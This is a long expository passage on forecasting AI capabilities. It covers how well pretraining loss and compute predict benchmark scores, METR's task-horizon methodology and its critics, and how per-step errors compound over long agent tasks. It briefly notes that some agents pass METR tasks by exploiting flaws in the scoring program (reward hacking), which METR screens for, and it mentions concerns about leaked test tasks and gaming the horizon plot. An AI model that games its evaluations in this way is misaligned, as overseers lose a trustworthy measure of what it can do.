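These results are for single questions, but forecasters mostly care about whole benchmarks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues that reported reliable scaling on downstream tasks. On 18 of the tasks (39%), scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and fell, showed no trend, scattered too widely, or stayed flat and then jumped.

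By this strict standard, a task whose scores follow a clean S-curve counts as a failure, because the flat lower part of the curve gives little idea of where the rise will begin. The 39% is therefore the share of tasks on which a forecaster could safely have extended a line, and better pretraining may well improve scores on many of the others.

Lourie and colleagues also varied the text they measured loss on. One group of models had trained on C4 and another on RedPajama, both collections of web text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, both groups' scores followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored much better than RedPajama models with the same or even a lower loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the same change reversed which training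 collection looked better. OpenAI measured all its published losses on code, so they may rank two models differently than losses on ordinary prose would.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, set out to find which choices in training cause such differences. They gathered more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The models they trained themselves had up to 420 million parameters, and they added public ones. For each model they plotted the loss on one text against the loss on another, or against the loss on the right answers to test questions. The points followed

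L_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are their floors, and K and κ are constants that they fitted. Then they changed one ingredient at a time, trained again from scratch, and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve.

Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer moved it moderately, and even changing how the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text were handled had a visible effect. Replacing the transformer, the standard design for language models, with a very different one called Mamba made little difference. Changing the model size, the length of text the model reads at once or the settings of the training algorithm had almost no effect.

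Mayilvahanan and colleagues predict the loss on right answers, before any rescaling or marking. So the training data changes how pretraining loss translates into that loss, even before the wrong options are considered. OpenAI has changed its tokenizer since 2023, and presumably its training data too, so a curve that converts loss to scores for 2023 models may be wrong for 2026 models.

### Keeping the recipe fixed

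Loss predicts test scores much better when developers keep the training recipe the same. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on the same text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. Models of different sizes had about the same test scores when they reached the same loss. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell below a certain value, then began to rise. Researchers call an ability emergent when it is absent in weaker models and appears in stronger ones. Du and colleagues saw such jumps even with measures that give partial credit, although many had suspected that all-or-nothing marking caused them.

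This supports using loss as a measure, since loss predicted ability better than model size did. It is less encouraging for forecasting, because someone who has only models with losses above the threshold sees scores no better than guessing and can't tell where the threshold lies. The same problem applies to Pachocki's expectation that new capabilities will appear at particular losses.

A forecaster can also leave the loss out and go straight from computation to score. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, whose pass rate on a set of programming problems called HumanEval it predicted from models with at most a thousandth of the computation. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested the direct approach more widely at Apple. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion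 tokens, and fitted scores on twelve benchmarks with

−log Q = A / C^α

In the formula −log Q = A/C^α, Q is the benchmark score, C is the training computation, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Multiple-choice scores are first rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. The formula produces an S-curve, in which the gains from each tenfold increase in computation first grow and then shrink. With α = 0.2, for example, each tenfold increase multiplies −log Q by 0.63, so a model that starts at a Q of 5% goes to 15%, 30%, 47%, 62% and then 74%.

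Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was 2 percentage points, or 4.7% of the score. It was under 1% of the score on SciQ, a test of science questions, but nearly 10% on school mathematics problems and 13% on one of the two programming tests.

Krajewski and colleagues also compared the direct formula with two versions of the two-step method, one using a straight line and the other an S-curve. The direct formula was off by 1.96% of the score on average, and the two-step versions by 6.7% and 6.4%. They describe the 1.96% as an average over all benchmarks, but it matches the average of their separate results for five multiple-choice tests. The comparison therefore seems to leave out mathematics and programming, where the direct formula did worst. They attribute the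 two-step method's larger errors to errors in the predicted loss, which grow when the second curve converts loss into scores. On average, the two-step curves also fitted the smaller runs less closely, so compounding errors may not be the whole explanation.

The result is good evidence that scores can follow a regular trend when almost nothing changes except scale, but it covers a narrow range. The largest run used about a fifteenth of Chinchilla's compute. The researchers left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, where a hidden threshold would make scores hard to predict. When they trained on C4 alone, performance on code and mathematics dropped to chance.

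### What the loss adds when scores are known

Averaging the loss over a large text may lose information. Two models can have the same average loss when one is moderately good at everything and the other is excellent at code and poor at conversation. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network of 19.5 million parameters to forecast a language model's scores on 66 tasks. The network receives the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens, together with the model's test scores so far. Its training data came from 144 runs, which combined six sizes of language model, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, with 24 sets of training data. In the trials, the network received the first fifth of a new run and forecast the rest.

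The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-curve. The network did better even though the researchers gave the S-curve the true future loss, which a forecaster would have to estimate. When given the early part of two runs, the network picked the one that would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curve.

Most of the improvement came from past scores rather than loss. Hu and colleagues trained a version of the network using only past scores, and it achieved about 90% of the gain. Individual token probabilities supplied the rest, and the average probability gave no benefit over past scores. On MMLU, the S-curve given the exact loss had an error of 3.6 points, compared with 3.9 for guessing each task's average score from the training examples.

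This result is serious evidence against using average loss to predict particular scores, but most forecasters have a different task. The network needs a run that has already begun, so it is of little use for predicting a model that a developer will start training next year. Its data also covered only classification tasks. The test runs did include unfamiliar designs and models of up to 12 billion parameters, and the S-curve's error on these was about four times its error on familiar ones.

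All these studies deal with models straight from pretraining, but people mostly use models after post-training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining computation and all the post-training they know how to do. They used about 5,000 existing results from open models on six benchmarks and tested more than 2,000 further models themselves. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve that 98% of the models should lie on or below. At 10²⁴ operations, the curves are at 83% for an instruction-following test, 54% for the hardest level of a mathematics test and 42% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

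To test whether the curve holds over time, they fitted it to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four benchmarks, including GPQA and a harder version of MMLU, the share of new models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many new models scored above the curve on mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions, mainly between the first two periods. The error in coverage averaged 2.2 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores computation.

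These are percentages of models, so they do not mean that the predicted scores were right to within 2 points. The share under the curve also can't exceed 100%, so an error in that direction can't be more than 2 points. Each new period was only three months long, so the stability that Zhang and colleagues report is real but short-term. Their mathematics results show that the same pretraining budget can lead to higher scores over time. On tests of knowledge, models straight from pretraining already scored close to the curve, but on mathematics they scored far below it. Loss measured at the end of pretraining should therefore predict knowledge scores better than mathematics scores.

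### A common capability score in place of the loss

Another approach relies on the fact that test scores predict one another. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the results of 77 public base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation between models. One combination, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding one that emphasizes reasoning and one that emphasizes programming raised this to about 97%.

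Within a family, the overall score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, but the slopes differ greatly. Ten times the computation raises it by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family and by 0.13 in the company's older OPT family. This is why a single curve from computation to scores fails when it mixes families. Ruan and colleagues let each family have its own line from computation to the common score, S, and assume that the step from S to a new test is the same for all:

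S = θ × log C + ν

log(score / (1 − score)) = β × S + α

C is training computation. Each family has its own θ and ν, and each test has its own β and α. S contains three numbers, one for each combination, so β has three weights.

The researchers fitted the second equation to weaker models and used it to predict the performance of stronger ones on tasks that others had listed as emergent. For two-digit multiplication, the typical error (root mean squared error) was about 10 points, compared with 35 for a curve based on computation alone. For unscrambling words, it was about 6 points, compared with 11. With enough models on the chart, the supposed jumps were steep but smooth increases. In May 2024 the researchers also published predictions for future models, and the models released by September, including one with 405 billion parameters, followed the predicted curves well.

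They did the same for two agent benchmarks. Leaving out the best models, they predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench to within about 1.5 points and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard to within about 6. HumanEval scores had a large weight in the predictions for both benchmarks, so programming ability seems to matter a good deal for agents. But these are only three predictions, all for agents with simple programs around them. Ruan and colleagues did not test models that reason at length or correct for test questions that leaked into training data.

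An observational law can't give a date by itself, because it needs standard test results from a model that already exists. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) addressed this with six methods that predict benchmark scores from either training computation or release date. The methods predict the score directly, through the main combination of test scores, or through an Elo rating, which is based on people choosing the better of two models' answers. They backtested the methods on 38 models, fitting each method to earlier releases and comparing its predictions with the results of later ones. For their forecast, they chose the method that uses release date to predict Elo rating, and Elo rating to predict the benchmark score.

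SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real software bugs. They forecast that by the start of 2026, the best agents would score 87% on it, and general-purpose agents with little effort put into getting the best out of the model would score 54%. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about the best result at the turn of the year. The same model scored about 74% when the benchmark's maintainers ran it in a deliberately bare agent program.

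The forecast for the best agents was about 6 points too high. The forecast for plain agents was about 20 points too low, if the maintainers' program is a fair equivalent of what Pimpale and colleagues had in mind. They had warned that their method ignored the new gains from longer reasoning and might be too cautious, but it was too cautious only for plain agents. They expected a gap of 33 points between a plain and an elaborate setup, but the actual gap was about 7, probably because developers had begun to train models to do much of what elaborate agent programs used to do. The common score predicted the level of the best agents a year ahead tolerably well, but it did not predict that the gap would narrow.

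### Noise, metrics and data

Test scores are hard to predict partly because they are noisy. At a score of 50%, a test of 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 points, enough to hide a real difference between two models of similar size. Testing too narrow a range of models can also hide a trend. Lourie and colleagues examined one set of results in which BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, shows no trend, and another with a wider range of losses in which the trend is visible. Researchers can reduce these problems by testing more models on more questions.

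The choice of metric can also hide progress. In the experiments of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, a Mamba model never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, yet its loss on the right answers fell along a regular curve. A forecaster can extrapolate that loss, but an employer or a regulator wants to know whether the model will answer correctly, which also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability on the right option, did not restore the link with computation for Schaeffer and colleagues, because it is calculated after the rescaling. They suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option separately, but nobody has shown that this works for large models.

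A test's format can also affect how scores change with loss. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one research group found that scores rose and fell as loss improved, while another found that they followed a clean curve. The first group used fewer answer options, but the two groups also used different model designs and presented the questions differently.

Even perfect tests with unlimited questions wouldn't remove the dependence on training data, because models trained on C4 lie on a different curve from models trained on another collection. The kind of text seems to make the difference. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models trained on a large collection called The Pile with models trained on a version without its duplicates, both lay on the same curve. A developer knows when it has changed its mix of text and can fit a new curve with a few small models.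 Outsiders have OpenAI's losses but not the data behind each model, so they can't tell which of the 13 models belong on one curve.

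## How task horizons are measured

METR can measure a model's task horizon without knowing the model's loss or training data. But it has to choose the tasks, the people used to time them and the curve it fits, and some of these choices change the result considerably.

### The tasks and the people who time them

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks from three sources. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplies 66 very short tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four files. HCAST supplies 157 longer ones in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The last five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, in which the agent has to improve a program or a model as much as it can. All the tasks are self-contained, and a program scores the results.

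Most of the human times come from contractors. According to METR, they are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours. One slow time raises the geometric mean less than it would raise an ordinary average.

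Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They note that METR typically had about four human attempts per task, but no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded. METR uses an expert's estimate for those tasks, which include all but five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers.

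### Running the agents

METR first uses a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, the program that turns it into an agent. Then it runs the agent on every task in the main suite, usually six or eight times, with a limit on tokens and time. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Some agents pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches the runs for signs of this, and several people check the suspicious ones. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

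Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs by one agent on one task were all passes or all fails. The figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and the agent's chance of success depended only on the task's length. An agent can usually do a given task or it can't, so METR learns much less from eight runs on one task than from one run on each of eight tasks.

### The success curve

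METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. The formula is

p = s(b × (log h − log t)), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls with length. The logistic function s turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

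p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

If a task is as long as the horizon, h/t is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. Halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by 2^b.

To find the 80% horizon, note that an 80% chance means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Setting (h/t)^b equal to 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

Take an agent with h = 12 hours and b = 0.6. Then 1/b is 1.67, (1/4)^1.67 is 0.099, and the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. A second agent with the same h but twice the slope has an 80% horizon of 3.8 hours:

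| Human time of the task | Success with b = 0.6 | Success with b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 95% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 16% |

The shallower curve is the realistic one. METR's first published 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was almost eleven times its 80% horizon, which implies that b is about 0.58. When b is this low, a small change in it changes the 80% horizon a lot, even if the 50% horizon stays the same.

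The same formula gives a horizon for any success rate. For 99% the odds are 99, so the 12-hour agent with b = 0.6 would have a horizon of 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

METR fits the curve separately for each model, choosing the values of h and b that make the agent's actual passes and fails most probable. Some tasks are variations on one another, so METR sorts the tasks into about 80 families of one to 20 tasks and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

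METR calculates the margins of error with a method called the bootstrap. It builds many alternative data sets by drawing task families at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, then drawing tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It fits the curve to each data set and reports the range that covers most of the resulting horizons. This range indicates how much the horizon might have differed if METR had collected other tasks of the same kind.

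METR uses a model's release date only to place its finished horizon estimate on the chart. The exponential trend therefore comes from the results, not from the logistic curve.

### Versions of the chart

Kwa and colleagues published the first version in March 2025, with 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or agents could easily cheat on them. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to new software for running the tests, which made little difference. The new suite changed the estimates for models that had not changed at all:

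| Model | First suite, minutes | Time Horizon 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, version of March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, later version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
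| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

Almost all the new estimates fall within the old margins of error, but the estimates for older models moved down and those for newer models moved up, which makes the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for selecting them. Switching from one reasonable set of tasks to another therefore shortened the measured doubling time by about a fifth.

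On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its program had used regularization, a common technique that here penalized large values of b, and this made every curve a little too shallow. A strong agent passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its 50% point lies near or beyond the longest ones, and a curve that is too shallow places that point too far out. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

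By then the suite was running out of tasks that the best agents failed. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee notes that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR said publicly that the measurement was extremely noisy. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Its page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a published horizon.

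Kinniment and colleagues responded to this shortage in their update of 20 November 2026 with the longer, more open-ended tasks that Newsroom America describes. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites the news site The Information as reporting that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold every year.

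A working week is about 40 hours, and the old suite had no task longer than 30, so this result relies on the new tasks. If the margin of error is a factor of two in each direction, as METR has often found for earlier models, the true horizon could be anywhere from 20 to 80 hours. The new long tasks have the same weakness as the old ones if their human times are expert estimates rather than timed attempts.

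### How far the choices move a result

In March 2026, before that update, METR published a study of its own assumptions. It tried about a dozen other ways to analyse the Time Horizon 1.1 results and reported how far each one moved recent models' horizons:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | often a factor of 2 either way | not given separately |
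| Shape of the success curve | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out the public tasks | usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | lower for most recent models |
| Errors in the human times | perhaps 30% lower (0–60%) | perhaps 20% higher (0–50%) |
| Counting all longer tasks as 8 hours | 10–15% lower | little change |

The choice of curve matters because strong agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person seconds. A steep logistic curve makes such failures almost impossible, so the fitted curve has to be shallower to account for them. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing the data so that the agent passed every task under 15 minutes, which was better than its real performance. The fitted 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A measure that falls when an agent does better is flawed,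 but the three-hour drop is small next to the margin of error of 5 to 66 hours.

Other curves are less sensitive to these odd failures. Some allow for a small chance of failure at any length, and others make no assumption about shape. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A simpler version of its own method, in which all models share one value of the slope b, predicted best. This suggests that there are too few results for any single model to estimate its slope well, which is a good reason to trust differences between models' 80% horizons less than those between their 50% horizons.

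Errors in the human times can make an agent appear to complete longer tasks than it has. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of about four. Averaging four successful attempts should bring 80% of the averages within a factor of about 1.7. But the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones that somebody overestimated. If ten tasks each take eight hours and METR lists two of them at 20, an agent that passes those two appears to have done 20-hour tasks.

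To estimate the size of this bias, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggests that the 50% horizon for the leading models is about 30% too long, though METR could not rule out any overestimate from zero to 60%. In a cruder test, METR counted every task over eight hours as exactly eight, which lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%. Some still exceeded eight hours, so the long horizons were not produced by a few greatly overestimated tasks.

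A few tasks of one type can change a model's measured horizon by hours. The instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Without those tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 drops from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from removing the RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 had a 100% success rate on one of these problems, up from zero for its predecessor, and at least 86% on three others, up from 25% or 50%. METR considers the results legitimate because Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks and the model is also good at other optimisation problems.

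The LessWrong user shash42 had made a similar objection in December 2025, in *How to game the METR plot*. Few of METR's tasks take between one and four hours, the range where most of the leading models' horizons lay that year, so a developer could raise its score by improving at a small number of tasks, even without intending to. The suite has to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, or about 16 doublings. If its 228 tasks were spread evenly, each doubling would have about 14, and many of those would be variations on one another. METR agrees that the selection of tasks is its largest source of uncertainty. Its margins of error account for chance in which tasks were chosen within the kinds it included, but not for the kinds it left out.

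Errors in different models' horizons are correlated because the models attempt largely the same tasks. A suite that happens to be easy for AI raises all their horizons together. Two models with overlapping error margins can still have a clear order if one passes nearly every task the other does, plus others.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

On METR's chart, the distance from 3 minutes to 30 is the same as the distance from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian asked whether those two steps take the same improvement in an agent. They used item-response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Their students were 26 AI models, and their questions were the 228 tasks. In their main model, an agent's log odds of success are

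log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × θ

where α measures the agent's ability, θ is the difficulty of the task, and β is the same for all agents. Difficulty is a function of human time, plus a random part for the task's family and another for the task itself. METR's formula amounts to assuming that this function is a straight line in the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend.

The fitted function is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI models, a typical 30-minute task is hardly more difficult than a typical 2-minute one. A small gain in ability is therefore enough to raise an agent's horizon from 2 minutes to 30, which is almost four doublings. Raising it from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger gain.

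The new curves were tested on held-out task families, using four scoring rules and three ways to weight the tasks. They did better than the shared-slope version of METR's method in all 12 combinations. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new horizons for those models lie outside METR's 95% margins. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch is little evidence of whether a 2026 model's published horizon is right.

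If agents improve at a steady rate, their true horizons should rise steeply between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly after that, rather than follow a straight line. METR's published horizons show no such jump because its method assumes a straight-line relationship between human time and difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian compared those horizons with their own estimates of ability, α, stretched and shifted to fit the same chart, and the two sets of points were almost identical (R² = 0.996). So the straight line on METR's chart describes the growth of ability on these tasks, and the minutes on its axis are only an approximate conversion of that ability into human time. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes and o1's is about 40, so most of the stretch where difficulty barely rises with human time lies between them. That tenfold difference is therefore not a reliable guide to how much better an agent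 must be to go from 4 hours to 40 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the published horizons, but they are concerned about longer tasks, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond the 30 hours that the old suite covered. Another flat stretch, say between one week and three, could allow a small improvement in agents to triple their horizons. A steep stretch would make progress appear to stall even while agents kept improving. A forecaster who extends the line to a month assumes that neither occurs.

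Lewis (2026) makes a broader form of this argument in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. A claim that AI is improving exponentially would need a scale on which one unit is always the same difference in capability, just as one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. He thinks no existing measure meets this standard. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scale doesn't obviously meet it either, because a different set of tasks could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. This matters less for the many forecasts of when agents will complete tasks of a certain length, because that date doesn't depend on whether the scale's units are equal.

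### What an 80% horizon means

A user who wants to rely on an agent will care more about the 80% horizon than the 50% horizon, and critics disagree about whether the published 80% horizons are too short or too long. Most of METR's alternative curves raise them, by up to a factor of two. But Jonas Moss claims, in a LessWrong post that Nguyen and Fithian list among the statistical critiques, that they are about ten times too long.

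METR and Moss address different questions. METR tested how the 80% point changes when it fits a different curve to the same pass rates. Stray failures on trivial tasks make the published curve too shallow, and a steeper one stays above 80% up to longer task lengths. Moss considers how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty. If a third of all one-hour tasks are like that, a third are much easier, with a 99% chance, and a third are much harder, with a 20% chance, the agent will complete a random one-hour task only 66% of the time. Its 80% horizon is one hour for tasks of average difficulty, but shorter, possibly far shorter, for tasks chosen at random.

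The random task is usually the relevant one for a user. METR's curve already partly allows for variation in difficulty, because METR fits it to the results on easy and hard tasks together. Nguyen and Fithian's main model provides a partial check on Moss's figure. It lets difficulty vary among tasks of the same length and then averages over that variation, as the question about a random task requires. For the strongest agents, its success curve almost matches the simpler method's. This makes a tenfold error in these agents' 80% horizons hard to believe, at least for tasks like METR's. However, the comparison used a shared slope, and METR's published values do not.

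If every model's 80% horizon were overestimated tenfold, correcting the error would delay the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by only about a year, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings at 3.6 months each.

### Errors in the level and errors in the pace

METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (29 November 2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler accounted for the uncertainty that comes from the small number of attempts, failed attempts, and tasks that no human completed, and calculated how it affects the horizons and the doubling time. The author is anonymous and had AI write almost all of the code, but has published it for others to check.

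The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Their margins of error widened by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. METR's average leaves out people who gave up. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish, so the recorded times are too short. METR's own correction for noise had the opposite effect, lowering the 50% horizons by about 30%. The two errors may roughly cancel, but nobody has yet estimated them together.

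ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another. It would move all the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3 but leave the doubling time unchanged. If every task really takes c times as long as METR recorded, every horizon is also c times as long, so the whole line on a logarithmic chart moves up by log c and keeps the same slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months it shifts a forecast date by a little over four months. An error in the doubling time is more serious because its effect grows with the length of the forecast. If the true doubling time is 10% longer than reported, a forecast for three years ahead will be almost twice as high as it should be, even if today's horizon is exactly right.

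METR may have given its harder tasks to its stronger contractors. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short relative to those for short tasks, making the measured doubling time too long. For example, if every tenfold increase in true task length were recorded as only an eightfold increase, a measured doubling time of 120 days would correspond to a true one of about 108. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the published data and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

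## From single steps to long tasks

METR's logistic fit describes how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but doesn't explain why. The simplest explanation is that a long task has many steps and the agent fails if it gets any of them wrong.

### How small gains compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and can't repair a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. To find how many steps it completes with probability s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms. That gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

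n = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. With p = 0.999 it is about 693.

| Reliability per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 80% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, ln(p) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate. Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore allows about ten times as many steps, though it adds less than one percentage point to the score on a single-step test.

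*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. An agent needs step accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96% to reach 50% horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Each doubling of the horizon requires a smaller gain in accuracy, from 21 points for the first to 4 for the last. This is a good reason not to read a flattening test score as a slowdown. But the formula doesn't show how hard it will be to halve the error rate again, and if each halving takes far more computation than the last, horizons will grow more slowly.

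### Execution without planning

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge to test whether models fail this way. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first word is "apple" (12) and the second is "river" (−30), the correct answers are 12 and then −18.

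They tested two families of open models, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion), which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of a flawless run by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99%, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, but accuracy per turn fell as the run went on, so the formula's assumption of a constant p is wrong for these models.

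The fall in accuracy could come from the growing amount of text or from the model's own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two causes by rewriting the model's past answers. When all the past answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone has some effect. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled text with more errors. Open models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but a history with errors still lowered their accuracy.

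Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct results instead of plausible continuations, or because they did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason, which supports the second explanation. Telling a model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem.

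Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model can do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even open models with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters failed beyond six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the formula applies, Gemini made one error in about 540 steps and GPT-5 one in about 9,800. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step would then produce the 18-fold difference in the length of task they can do.

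Adding numbers is very different from software engineering. The scoring treats any error as final, whereas a programmer can often run the code, notice a fault and fix it. Sinha and colleagues did find self-conditioning in several more realistic agent benchmarks, and they describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's first results, with human minutes in place of steps. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured by how long a person would need. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls like the activity of a radioactive substance:

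probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

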